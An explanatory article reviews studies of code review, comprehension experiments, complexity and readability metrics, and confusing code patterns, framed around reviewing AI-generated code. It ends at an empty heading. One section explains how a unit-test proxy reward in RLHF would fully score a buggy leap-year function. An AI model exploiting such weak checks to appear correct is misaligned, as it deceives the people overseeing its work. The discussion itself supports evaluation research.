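# Code readability and complexity as barriers to catching bugs in AI-generated code

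## Reading code to find a bug: what a reviewer does and how success is counted

Code review is the examination of a program, or a change to one, to decide whether to accept it. On most software teams, one programmer proposes a change, and one or more colleagues read it, comment on it, and either approve it or send it back. One purpose is to catch defects, or bugs, which are places where the program does something other than what it should. People now also review programs written by language models, often with no human author to explain them.

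How well a review goes depends partly on how readable and understandable the code is. Readability is how easily a person can read a program's text, judging by its layout, names and structure. Understandability is how accurately and quickly a reader can work out what the program does. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, points to evidence from both code and ordinary prose that the two do not always go together. A reviewer can find a program easy to read and still misunderstand it.

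### Reading the logic and running tests

A reviewer can read a program and reason about what it will do, or run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A unit test automates the comparison for one piece of code and one input. Take this short Python function, whose job is to report whether a year is a leap year:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
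```

The expression `year % 4` gives the remainder after division by 4, and `!=` means "is not equal to". The function therefore returns True for years divisible by 4 but not by 100. It omits the Gregorian calendar's rule that a century year is a leap year if it is divisible by 400. The function correctly returns False for 2023, True for 2024 and False for 1900, but it also returns False for 2000, which was a leap year.

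A reviewer who knows the calendar sees the problem at once, because the number 400 appears nowhere in the code. Tests on 2023, 2024 and 1900 would all pass, even though they cover an ordinary year, an ordinary leap year and the century exception, and make each condition in the code come out both true and false. A tool that measures how much of the code the tests have run would report full coverage, since the missing rule has no line to run. A random input is also unlikely to expose the bug, because the function gives a wrong answer for only one year in 400.

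A reviewer who has never heard of the 400-year rule for leap years can read the faulty line perfectly and still approve it. Software researchers separate faults of commission, where the code contains something incorrect, from faults of omission, where the programmer left something out. Feitelson (2021) observes in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* that a reader can see a fault of commission on the page but will notice an omission only if they already have some idea of what the code is meant to do. Testers need that knowledge too, because whoever writes a unit test has to supply the expected answer. A tester who believes that 2000 was not a leap year will write a test that the faulty function passes.

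A test that exposes a defect helps only if somebody notices the bad result. *Efectividad de técnicas de prueba de software aplicadas por sujetos novicios* (2015), an experiment with undergraduates, separately measures the share of all defects that a student's test cases reveal and the share that the student notices. If the test cases reveal three of six defects and the student notices one of them, the scores are 50% and 17%.

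Experiments disagree on whether reading code finds more faults than testing it. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, recruited 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students. The study used four programs containing 34 faults in total. Each participant worked on three of the programs and used three methods: reading the code, functional testing (choosing inputs from the specification without looking at the code) and structural testing (choosing inputs to run every statement). The professionals found more faults by reading than by either kind of testing. Among the students, reading tied with functional testing in one group, and no method stood out in the other. Olorisade, Vegas and Juristo, in *Determining the effectiveness of three software evaluation techniques through informal aggregation*, combined eight student experiments from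 Spain and Uruguay and found that both kinds of testing outperformed reading.

Experience may explain some of this, since students are still learning to read code well. Across the studies, the methods found different faults. Basili and Selby's readers found more interface faults, which arise where one part of a program passes data to another, while functional testing found more control faults, such as wrong conditions. Runeson and Andrews also report that testers and inspectors found different defects. The testers detected more, but the inspectors traced a larger share of theirs to the source. A reviewer who stops reading code and relies on tests therefore misses some kinds of defects more than others, whether the total found rises or falls.

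These experiments also used a stricter kind of reading than most reviewers practise. Participants worked out what each small part of the program did, combined the parts into a description of the whole, and compared that description with a written specification. *Code Review Comprehension* (Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues, 2025) is a better source on everyday habits. The researchers watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 reviews from their own work queues while thinking aloud. The reviewers mostly read the code, and tried out the change in only four reviews. They tended to read changes of up to about 176 lines from start to finish, and to split larger ones into pieces or sort them by difficulty. One team lead said of very large changes: "If the PR is really really big, I trust in the CI". (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change; CI, or continuous integration, is the server that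 runs a project's tests automatically.) That is one person's remark, but the researchers had chosen their reviewers for experience or on the recommendation of colleagues, and there is little reason to think that ordinary reviewers would read larger changes before relying on CI.

### Bottom-up and top-down reading

Psychologists of programming have described two directions in which people can work to understand code. Wyrich's history of the field credits the bottom-up account to Ben Shneiderman and Richard Mayer, who proposed in 1979 that programmers recognise what small groups of statements do, then join these chunks into larger ones until they understand the whole program.

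The most laborious form of bottom-up reading is tracing, which means simulating the program in one's head on a particular input. Tracing relies heavily on working memory, the mind's short-term store. In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) showed 15 people ten assignments such as `x = 4`, for two seconds each, and then asked for the values. Participants recalled about seven on average. Tracing real code is harder because the reader must calculate as well as remember, and in further experiments people accidentally swapped the values of different variables. Half the participants traced simple programs line by line, while the other half started at the last line and looked up values as they needed them. Starting at the last line led to more memory errors. Participants could not use pen and paper, but reviewers can, so the experiments probably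 overstate the difficulty in practice.

Ruven Brooks set out the top-down account in full in 1983. In this account, a reader first guesses what the program is for, then looks for signs that confirm or refute the guess. Brooks called these signs beacons, meaning familiar lines or names from which a reader infers what a larger piece of code does. Stanley Letovsky later argued that readers are opportunists who work top-down or bottom-up depending on the material, and the reviews that Gonçalves and colleagues watched fit his description well.

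A bottom-up reader can easily trace the leap-year function, but tracing alone does not reveal the bug. Working through the input 2000 shows that the function returns False, and the reader recognizes this as an error only by comparing it with what the function should return. A top-down reader makes that comparison from the start, so finding the bug depends on how good their expectation is. Someone who expects checks for 4, 100 and 400 will notice that the 400 check is missing. Someone who vaguely remembers that "centuries are different" will see `year % 100`, take it as confirmation, and stop.

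As Wyrich recounts, David Littman and colleagues found that some programmers systematically traced how data moved through a whole program, while others read only what seemed relevant to their task. The systematic readers succeeded at modifying the program more often than those who stopped early.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose that a reviewer judges 100 programs, 60 of them correct and 40 wrong, with these results:

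| | Approves | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 60 correct programs | 54 | 6 |
| 40 wrong programs | 10 | 30 |

The false approval rate is the share of wrong programs that the reviewer judges correct, here 10 of 40, or 25%. A false alarm is an objection to correct code. The reviewer raises one on 6 of the 60 correct programs, or 10%. Overall, the reviewer is right about 84 of the 100 programs.

Neither error rate means much without the other. A reviewer who approves all 100 programs raises no false alarms and gets 60 verdicts right, but has a false approval rate of 100%. The false approval rate is also easily confused with the share of approved programs that are wrong, which here is 10 of 64, or about 16%. That share depends on how many of the submitted programs are wrong. With the same false alarm rate and the same 25% false approval rate, but only 4 wrong programs in the 100, about 1% of the approved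 programs would be wrong.

The defect detection rate is the share of defects, rather than of wrong programs, that the reviewer finds. If the 40 wrong programs contain 80 defects and the reviewer finds 36, the rate is 45%, even though the reviewer rejected three quarters of those programs. Finding one defect is enough to reject a program that has five. A reviewer can also reject a program for a bad reason. Someone who rejects the leap-year function because they mistakenly believe 1900 was a leap year has reached the right verdict, but has found no defect and raised a false alarm.

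The term "false positive" has two opposite meanings in this literature. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), an inspection experiment that scored readers on both defects found and false positives, uses it for false alarms. Some researchers who study human feedback on AI systems use it for wrong answers that people accept.

### What experiments ask people to do

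Much of the evidence about hard-to-read code comes from experiments in which no one was asked to review it. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich et al., 2022) classified 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019, many of which used more than one task. The right-hand column below applies the main tasks to the leap-year function.

| Task | Experiments | What a participant might do with the leap-year function |
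|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about the code | 33 | Explain correctly why it returns False for 1900 |
| Predict the output | 26 | State correctly that it returns False for 2000 |
| Summarise the code | 22 | Write "checks for leap years" |
| Rate how comprehensible it is | 10 | Give a single short line top marks |
| Find a bug | 7 | Search until something turns up |
| Judge whether the code is correct | 1 | Decide, with no hint either way |

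A participant could do well on the first four tasks without suspecting a defect. In output prediction, an answer is even scored as correct for reproducing the program's mistake. Finding a known bug is closer to review, but participants have been told there is a bug, so they have a reason to keep looking. A reviewer may be looking at a correct program and has to decide when to stop. An experiment in which every program is faulty also cannot measure how often people reject correct ones.

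The single entry in the last row makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because Wyrich and colleagues collected experiments designed to measure understanding, which mostly excluded work on inspection and testing. More importantly, none of the 95 experiments examined how understanding code affects anything else. It is plausible that reviewers will catch more bugs in a version of the code that people understand better, but that is an assumption these experiments did not test.

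The tasks also don't reliably measure the same thing. Wyrich reports that the few studies to compare common measures of comprehension overwhelmingly found no correlation between them. Opinions are a particular worry, because people may sincerely believe they have understood code when they have not. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021), a review of human experiments on readability, found that 83.3% measured whether participants gave correct answers and 55.6% asked for their opinions. Speed and accuracy can also diverge. Feitelson describes an experiment in which loops that counted down took readers a little longer, whereas loops that started or ended in an unusual place caused more mistakes. He suggests that time reflects difficulty and errors reflect surprise. Surprising code is the greater danger for a reviewer, since a slow reader may still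 judge the code correctly.

Feitelson also warns that participants can find some bugs, such as the use of a variable that holds no value, by scanning for a suspicious line without understanding the program. An experiment built on such bugs may show no effect of confusing code because participants didn't need to understand the code to find them.

Just over half of the 95 experiments used only students, and the median number of participants was 34. The most common source of code was the researchers themselves. Researchers usually acknowledge such limits but seldom know how much they matter. *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and colleagues, 2023) counted 409 mentions of possible threats to validity in the same 95 papers, of which 31 cited supporting evidence. The choice of comprehension measure was among the three threats mentioned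 most often.

### Human judgement as a training signal

Human verdicts on a language model's code can also shape how the model writes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, developers usually train a second model to predict those ratings, and they then train the first model to produce outputs that score higher. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use a proxy reward, an automatic score that stands in for the judgement they want. For code, the proxy might be the share of a few unit tests that a program passes. With tests on 2023, 2024 and 1900, the faulty leap-year function earns full marks, just as a version with the missing rule would. A human rater who ran the same three tests without reading the code would also give it full marks.

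## How readability and complexity are measured, and how well the measures predict understanding

It is impractical to test people's understanding of a program every time it changes, so researchers and tool makers compute scores from the code itself. Complexity metrics mostly count features of the control flow, which is the order in which statements run and where that order can branch. Readability models predict how readable people would rate the code.

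### Cyclomatic and Cognitive Complexity

Thomas McCabe introduced cyclomatic complexity in 1976. To compute it, one draws the program as a graph, with a node for each block of code that runs straight through and an edge for each possible step from one block to another. The metric is

M = E − N + 2P

where E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes, and P the number of separate graphs, normally one per function. M counts the linearly independent paths through the program, a basic set of routes from which one can build all the others. Here is a correct version of the leap-year function, written with nested conditions:

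```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:
        if year % 100 == 0:
            if year % 400 == 0:
                return True
            return False
        return True
    return False
```

Its graph has eight nodes: three conditions, four return statements and a shared exit. Two edges leave each condition and one leaves each return, which makes ten edges. M is therefore 10 − 8 + 2 = 4. For a single function, counting the decision points and adding one gives the same answer. *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (Esposito, Janes and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula with P in place of 2P. That version agrees with the one above if an edge is added from each function's exit back to its start.

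Each of the four paths handles a different kind of year, for example 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000, so a tester needs one input of each kind to cover every path. Hao, Durães and colleagues (2025) point out in *NRevisit* that cyclomatic complexity describes how hard code is to test, although developers often treat it as a measure of how hard it is to understand.

A programmer could also write the same rule as a single Boolean expression, meaning one that comes out true or false:

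```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

This version has no `if`, so its cyclomatic complexity is 1. Some tools give it a 3 because they also count `and` and `or` as decision points, since Python skips the right-hand side when the left-hand side determines the result.

SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, introduced Cognitive Complexity in 2017 to measure how hard code is to understand. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) summarise its rules in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*. Shorthand that condenses several statements into one adds nothing to the score. Each break in straight-line flow, such as a loop, a condition or a run of logical operators, adds 1. A loop or condition inside another adds a further 1 for each level of nesting. The three nested `if` statements therefore add 1, 2 and 3, for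 a total of 6. The single expression scores 2, one for `and` and one for `or`.

| Version of the leap-year function | Cyclomatic | Cyclomatic, counting `and` and `or` | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, three nested `if` statements | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Correct, single expression | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Faulty, without the 400-year rule | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two correct versions return the same answer for every year, yet one scores up to four times as high as the other. A rise in either metric can therefore come entirely from how someone wrote the program. A low score also doesn't show that code is correct. The faulty function in the last row never scores higher than a correct one, and it has the lowest score in the table on two of the three counts because it lacks a condition that the problem requires.

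The metrics can also give conflicting results for the same code. Muñoz Barón and colleagues compare a loop containing a condition with a `switch` statement, which picks one of several cases. Both have two decision points and so a cyclomatic complexity of 3, but the loop scores 3 on Cognitive Complexity and the `switch` scores 1. The gap can be much larger in whole classes (bundles of related functions). One Java class that Esposito and colleagues used scored 110 on cyclomatic complexity and 0 on Cognitive Complexity, probably because it held about 110 functions with no branches, each of which adds 1 to the cyclomatic total.

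### Readability models

To build a readability model, researchers have people rate code snippets and measure features of the code, such as line length and the number of blank lines. They then use the ratings and features to train a classifier that sorts snippets into readable and non-readable (Scalabrino, 2018).

Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer published an influential model of this kind in 2010. They had 121 computer science students each rate the same 100 Java snippets on a five-point scale. The model's features included line length, indentation, blank lines, comments, the length and number of identifiers (the names of variables and functions), and counts of loops, branches, operators and punctuation. Maximum line length was the most important. Later researchers added visual features, such as whether operators line up on the screen, and textual ones, such as whether comments use the same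 vocabulary as the code. Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, report that combining textual with structural features made the predictions more accurate.

This greater accuracy applies to predicting opinions about how readable code is. Buse and Weimer chose simple snippets that readers could judge without context and that contained no difficult algorithms. The snippets averaged about ten lines, excluding comments and blanks, according to *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025). That design isolates surface readability well, but it leaves out most of what makes a real change hard to review. Scalabrino and colleagues give the example of four short, well-named lines that fetch a browser cookie and attach it to a web request. These lines would score well on every readability model, but a reader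 who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the fetching function might return nothing, which could make the next line fail.

### Testing the metrics against readers

Scalabrino and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether any of these metrics predict understanding. They took 50 Java methods (functions that belong to a class), most of them 30 to 70 lines long, from ten open-source systems. They recruited 63 participants, of whom 13 were professional developers and most of the rest undergraduates. Each participant saw up to eight methods and could browse the surrounding code and the web. After reading a method, the participant chose either "I understood" or "I cannot understand". Those who claimed to understand then answered three questions with the code hidden. The researchers compared the resulting 444 evaluations with 121 metrics covering the code, its documentation and the reader's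 experience.

Individually, the metrics barely predicted understanding. After the researchers dropped metrics that duplicated one another, 73 remained, and 51 of those showed no correlation with any measure of understanding. The strongest correlations were about 0.16 in size, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One of these was the opposite of what would be expected, with fewer correct answers for methods that had more coherent vocabulary. Machine-learning models that combined the metrics did better, reaching a correlation of 0.37 with the share of correct answers, but their predictions were still typically off by about one question in three.

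The study's most worrying result for code review is how often participants overestimated their understanding. They said they understood the method in about 69% of evaluations. In about 20% of all evaluations, they said so but answered at most one of the three questions correctly, so roughly three in ten claims of understanding were wrong by that standard. This is the study's closest measure to a reviewer approving code after misreading it, and no metric had a correlation with it above 0.11.

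Two features of the study make its negative result less conclusive. The questions covered what an abbreviation such as "CMS" meant, what a call to another method was for, and why the code used an outside library. None required the reader to follow a branch or predict an output, and a count of branches is unlikely to predict whether someone knows what "CMS" stands for. The researchers also compared metrics with individual evaluations. Understanding varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person, and a score computed from code alone cannot account for differences between readers.

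Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged out those differences. They pooled data from ten earlier studies, including the one by Scalabrino and colleagues, computed the Cognitive Complexity of each of the 427 snippets, and compared it with the snippet's average result.

| Measure of understanding | Studies | Snippets | Pooled correlation with Cognitive Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 |
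| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 |
| Ratings of ease | 4 | 203 | −0.29 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 |

People took longer over code with a higher score and rated it as harder, but they made only slightly more mistakes. The correlation between score and correct answers varied widely, from −0.52 in one study to 0.57 in another, where people answered *more* questions correctly on higher-scoring code. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers compensated for difficulty by slowing down. If so, complexity could lead to more mistakes in code review, where a reviewer with a queue to clear may not slow down enough. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with the pooled data.

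Snippet length could also explain the correlation with time. Longer snippets tend to contain more branches, and they take longer to read whether or not the branches confuse anyone. The pooled analysis did not separate the effects of length and branching, nor did it compare Cognitive Complexity with older metrics. Esposito and colleagues report that Luigi Lavazza and colleagues later made that comparison and found neither Cognitive nor cyclomatic complexity clearly better. Most of the snippets in the pooled analysis were also simple. Only two of the ten studies included any that scored above 15, the threshold above which SonarSource's tool flags a function as too complex.

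Esposito and colleagues used more demanding material, asking 216 developers with one to four years of Java experience to rate how easy 12 classes from Apache projects were to understand. The ratings had a correlation of −0.38 with cyclomatic complexity and −0.33 with Cognitive Complexity, so the newer metric did no better than the one it was meant to improve on. Developers mostly found classes with low complexity scores easy, but disagreed about those with high scores.

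The same developers were asked whether each class had a design or coding problem. The researchers had agreed beforehand that ten of the classes did. Between 60% and 75% of participants saw a problem in the five classes that were most obviously tangled or large, including the two that SonarSource's tool had flagged for excessive Cognitive Complexity. Only 28% saw one in a fairly simple class with minor flaws. Complicated code may therefore make some readers more wary. But the problems mostly concerned maintainability rather than wrong outputs, and in two cases the complexity was itself one of the listed problems, so the result is weak evidence about whether readers would catch a bug.

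### Brain scans, rereading and simulated readers

If scores computed from code predict so little, one alternative is to measure the reader. Norman Peitek and colleagues did this in a 2018 study using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. As Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe it, 16 students worked out the output of 12 short Java snippets in a scanner, and the researchers treated a drop in activity in certain brain areas as a sign of concentration. Higher cyclomatic complexity was associated with *less* concentration, the opposite of what one would expect. Higher values on metrics that count a program's operators and operands, or the dependencies between its operations, were associated with more concentration. Peitek's team warned against relying on such a small sample, and the study is also the only source of the 0.00 in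 the table above. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) cites another fMRI study, published by Peitek and colleagues in 2021, as part of the evidence that complexity metrics have, at best, a weak relationship with how people behave.

Hao and colleagues tried to infer difficulty from rereading. They divided four Java programs into regions and used an eye tracker to count how often each of 35 programmers returned to each region, while an electroencephalography (EEG) cap recorded electrical activity on the scalp. The researchers used the EEG recordings to estimate mental effort. The complexity metrics did not correspond well to effort. A program that simulates a grid of living and dying cells scored highest on every metric, but a sorting program required the most effort (50.4 against 44.5 on the researchers' scale).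 The sorting program had the same Cognitive Complexity, 12, as a program that removes duplicates from a list, which scored only 28.5 for effort.

Rereading, by contrast, had a correlation of up to 0.99 with effort. That figure overstates the relationship because the researchers added up the EEG signal over all of a programmer's visits to a region, so more visits almost automatically meant more measured effort. Rereading also had a smaller advantage when used to predict effort. In the most flexible statistical model, the better rereading count explained 77% of the variation on average, compared with 73% for either cyclomatic or Cognitive Complexity. Eye tracking requires someone to read the code, so it might show a team that a particular reviewer had struggled, but it cannot score a program in advance.

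Lehmen and colleagues tested whether a model of human behaviour could predict readers' answers. The model, Centaur, is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that other researchers had further trained on data from 160 psychology experiments, none of them about understanding programs. Lehmen's team gave Centaur and the original Llama 3.1 the materials from nine earlier studies of code comprehension and measured how much probability each assigned to the participants' answers. Centaur did better in seven of the nine studies, but the overall gain was small, equivalent to giving a typical human answer a probability of about 20% instead of 16%.

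The two studies in which Centaur did not improve on Llama both used tiny code patterns chosen because people misread them, and these are the patterns reviewers most need to be warned about. Nearly half of all answers were Buse and Weimer's readability ratings, and for that study hiding the code from the models made relatively little difference to their predictions. A person's earlier ratings may be a good predictor of their next one, whatever the code looks like. The researchers also did not compare Centaur with complexity metrics, so nobody yet knows whether it would outperform them.

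De Silva and colleagues used ordinary code features to train models to predict which of two snippets people would find easier, rather than how easy each one was. The data were ratings and answers from experiments by Buse and Weimer and by Scalabrino and colleagues. Models that scored snippets one at a time often did worse than crude baselines, such as always guessing the most common answer, and beat them by at most 33% on average. Models that compared pairs beat their own baselines by up to 138% on average when predicting the combined judgement of all readers, and by up to 75% for individual developers. The two tasks have different baselines, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that models can predict which of two snippets is easier more reliably than how easy a single snippet is.

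### When a study reports that code became more complex

Researchers have used cyclomatic complexity and counts of helper functions to describe how a language model's programs changed after training on human feedback, and similar metrics to compare human-written and AI-written code. Readers need to know whether the researchers totaled or averaged the scores across functions to interpret a change in complexity. For example, a function with nine decision points has a cyclomatic complexity of 10. Splitting it into two functions with four and five decision points gives scores of 5 and 6, which raises the total to 11 but lowers the average to 5.5.

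Comparisons of complexity scores also depend on whether the programs solve the same task, whether they are correct, and how long they are. A model's code will score higher if the model learns to handle a special case it previously missed, but also if it wraps the same logic in needless nesting. Comparing only correct solutions to the same problem avoids mistaking the first change for the second. Comparing solutions of similar length helps to separate tangled code from code that is just long.

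With those checks in place, a sizeable rise in complexity is reasonable evidence that people will read the code more slowly and like it less, but weak evidence that they will misunderstand it. None of these validation studies tested whether reviewers approve more incorrect programs when complexity scores are higher. Slower reading could lead hurried reviewers to miss more bugs, but visible complexity could also make them suspicious enough to reject the code.

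## Control flow and small confusing patterns as causes of misreading

A complexity score describes a whole function, but a reader can misread a single line. Dan Gopstein and colleagues at New York University looked for the smallest pieces of code that mislead programmers, which they called atoms of confusion. A pattern qualifies if experiments show that people misread it more often than an equivalent form. *Atoms of Confusion* (Gopstein, 2017) defines confusion as believing that code will behave differently from how it actually runs, so programmers can be confused without feeling confused. A reviewer who is confidently wrong sees no reason to slow down or run the code, as one who feels lost could.

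### How a reader computes the wrong result

Here is an atom of confusion in the C language:

```c
int a = 1;
int b = 5;
++a || ++b;
printf("%d %d\n", a, b);
```

The operator `++` adds 1 to a variable, `||` means "or", and the last line prints both values. The table compares what the program does with a typical misreading.

| Line | What happens | What the misreader believes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | `a` is 1 and `b` is 5 | The same |
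| 3, left of the "or" | `a` becomes 2, which C treats as true | `a` becomes 2 |
| 3, right of the "or" | Nothing, because one true side settles an "or" | `b` becomes 6 |
| 4 | Prints `2 5` | Prints `2 6` |

A plainer program does the same thing:

```c
int a = 1;
int b = 5;
a = a + 1;
if (a == 0) {
    b = b + 1;
}
printf("%d %d\n", a, b);
```

Line 3 sets `a` to 2. Line 4 checks whether `a` is 0. It isn't, so the program skips line 5 and prints `2 5`. The reader can now see that the second addition depends on a condition. In the short version, the reader has to know that C skips the right-hand side of an "or" when the left is true, and that C implicitly converts any number other than 0 to "true". The complexity metrics don't rate the short version as more complex. Cognitive Complexity is 1 for both versions, and basic cyclomatic complexity is 2 for the plain version and 1 for the short one.

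Adding 1 to `a` inside a larger expression is a side effect, because the expression changes a variable as well as producing a value. The timing of side effects also confuses readers. If `a` is 3, `b = ++a` sets both variables to 4, but `b = a++` gives `b` the old value, 3, and leaves `a` at 4. Conversions between number types can mislead readers too. In C and Java, `3 / 2` is 1, because dividing one whole number by another discards the remainder. Storing the result in a variable that can hold fractions gives 1.0, although many readers expect 1.5.

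Readers can misread a negated condition by applying "not" to each half separately. In `!(a > 3 && b > 3)`, `!` means "not" and `&&` means "and". If `a` is 5 and `b` is 2, the part in brackets is false, so the whole condition is true. A reader who interprets it as "`a` is not above 3 and `b` is not above 3" concludes that it is false. Shulamyt Ajami, Yossi Woodbridge and Dror Feitelson tested 220 professional programmers on snippets that did similar things with different structures. According to Langhout and Aniche's summary of the results in *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021), negations made conditions harder to understand, and snippets with `for` loops were much harder than snippets with `if` statements.

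With nested conditions, a reader also has to keep track of which `else` belongs to which `if`. In this Java example, the layout is misleading:

```java
int a = 2;
int r = 3;
if (a > 5)
    if (a > 8)
        r = 1;
else
    r = 7;
```

Java ignores indentation and attaches the `else` to the nearest `if` that lacks one, which is `if (a > 8)`. Because `a` is not above 5, the program skips everything after the first condition and `r` stays 3. A reader who trusts the indentation pairs the `else` with `if (a > 5)` and answers 7. Lining up the `else` with the inner `if` removes the misleading cue without changing what the program does. This mismatch can't occur in Python, where indentation determines which `if` an `else` belongs to.

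### The 2017 experiments in C

Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, looked for confusing patterns in winning programs from the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, whose entrants try to write the most baffling programs they can. Two researchers picked out 19 patterns that both thought confusing. *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team tested these patterns with 63 pairs of snippets, each snippet about four lines long. One snippet in each pair contained a candidate pattern and the other did the same thing without it. Each of 73 participants saw 84 of the 126 snippets and wrote down what they thought each would print.

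People made significantly more mistakes with 15 of the 19 patterns. In their conference slides, Gopstein and colleagues give an effect size for each, where 0.1 is small and 0.5 is large. The table shows a selection.

| Pattern | Example | What the reader needs to know | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of literal encoding | `printf("%d", 013)` | A leading 0 means base 8, so this prints 11 | 0.60 |
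| Assignment as value | `V1 = V2 = 3;` | An assignment has a value of its own | 0.42 |
| Logic as control flow | `V1 && F2();` | `F2` runs only if `V1` is true | 0.41 |
| Post-increment | `V1 = V2++;` | `V1` gets the old value of `V2` | 0.34 |
| Type conversion | `(double)(3/2)` | The division comes first, so the value is 1.0 | 0.29 |
| Omitted curly braces | `if (V) F(); G();` | `G` runs whatever the value of `V` | 0.14 |
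| Implicit predicate | `if (4 % 2)` | The remainder is 0, which C treats as false | 0.10 |
| Constant variable (not confirmed) | `int V1 = 5; printf("%d", V1);` | Nothing unusual | 0.00 |

The share of correct answers was 60 percentage points lower when a number was written in octal as `013` than when it was written as `11`. For the implicit predicate, the weakest confirmed pattern, the gap was 10 points. Expert opinion was a poor guide to which patterns cause mistakes. The GNU coding standards, a widely used style guide, advise against assignments inside `if` conditions but accept them in `while` conditions. Both kinds of assignment had large effects in the experiment, at 0.64 and 0.52.

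In a second experiment, 43 participants worked out the output of four contest-winning programs. The researchers first tidied each program's layout and replaced its names, then made one version with the atoms and one without. No participant saw both versions of the same program. People reading the versions without atoms were five times as likely to get the whole output right and gave up a quarter as often, so the atoms still mattered when other code surrounded them. But the contest's entrants use many such patterns on purpose, and the researchers removed all of them at once, so the gain from removing one or two from ordinary code is probably much smaller.

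### Java students, braces and indentation

Langhout and Aniche repeated the snippet experiment in Java with 132 computer science students, most of them in their first year. Each student saw up to seven snippets. Seven of the 14 patterns led to significantly more mistakes:

| Pattern | Wrong answers with the atom | Wrong answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic as control flow | 22 of 27 (81%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
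| Change of literal encoding | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Type conversion | 13 of 23 (57%) | 1 of 19 (5%) |
| Post-increment or decrement | 17 of 31 (55%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |
| Poor indentation, no braces | 17 of 33 (52%) | 0 of 26 (0%) |
| Pre-increment or decrement | 17 of 34 (50%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |
| Omitted curly braces | 13 of 32 (41%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| All 14 patterns | 145 of 390 (37%) | 55 of 410 (13%) |

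Langhout and Aniche describe mistakes as 2.7 to 56 times more likely with these seven atoms, but those figures are odds ratios, which exaggerate the difference when mistakes are common. For logic as control flow, the odds of a wrong answer were 22 to 5 with the atom and 8 to 20 without it, an odds ratio of 11, but the error rate rose from 29% to 81%, a little under threefold. The 56 is also very imprecise. It is for the indentation pattern, where nobody got the clean version wrong, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 999.

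Bad indentation did much harm only when the code also lacked curly braces, which mark where a block begins and ends in Java. When badly indented code had braces, 2 of 33 answers were wrong, compared with none of 24 for well-indented code. Readers seem to manage as long as either the braces or the indentation shows the structure. An automatic formatter can fix indentation, so this is one of the easier causes of misreading to remove.

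The students were worse at recognising which patterns misled people. Shown two versions of a program side by side, 28 of 30 chose the one without braces as more confusing. But for type conversion, which raised the error rate from 5% to 57%, only 8 of 28 chose the version with the atom, and 11 said neither was confusing. For number encoding, more students chose the plain version than the one with the atom. If reviewers share these blind spots, asking them which code is hard to read will miss some of the patterns they most often get wrong.

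### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In these experiments, a wrong answer alone doesn't show what the programmer misread. In their 2020 study, Gopstein and colleagues asked five master's students and nine professional C++ programmers to think aloud while working out eight C snippets each, and then questioned them about their reasoning. The programmers gave 17 wrong answers, all on snippets that the researchers had designed to be confusing. The intended confusing pattern was the only cause of ten of these errors, and something else partly or wholly caused the other seven.

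One snippet contained the condition `0 && 1 || 2`, which was meant to test whether people know that C evaluates "and" before "or". Two students got it wrong for reasons unrelated to the order. One thought that 2 could not count as true, and the other was confused by a condition with no variable in it. A professional who believed that C works from left to right got the right answer because both rules give the same result here, but his rule would have given him the wrong answer on `2 || 1 && 0`. He answered all eight snippets correctly, even though he could not work out `10 % 3` by counting on his fingers, since he only needed to know that the remainder was not 0.

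Gopstein and colleagues conclude that a correct answer doesn't necessarily show understanding, and that experiments like theirs may underestimate misunderstanding. They list three correct answers, out of 95, that rested on a mistaken belief or a gap in knowledge, which shows that this can happen but doesn't suggest that it happened often. Participants may have held other false beliefs that they never voiced. The snippets also introduced difficulties of their own. One programmer knew that `V1` held 2 and `V2` held 1 but wrote the values in the wrong order, perhaps because of the numbers in the names.

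The effect of operator order also depends on what is measured. It was small for answers in C (0.14) and not significant among the Java students. But *Seeing confusion through a new lens*, an eye-tracking study of people reading Python, found that clarifying the order cut the time spent looking at the relevant region by 38.6% and the number of attempts at an answer by 28%. People who eventually answer correctly may still have needed more than one try.

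Experience made a large difference in the think-aloud study. The students got 14 of 40 answers wrong, and the professionals got 3 of 72 wrong. The exact rates are not reliable because the study had so few participants and all the professionals came from one company. But the gap is a good reason not to apply the Java students' 37% error rate to experienced reviewers.

### What brain recordings add

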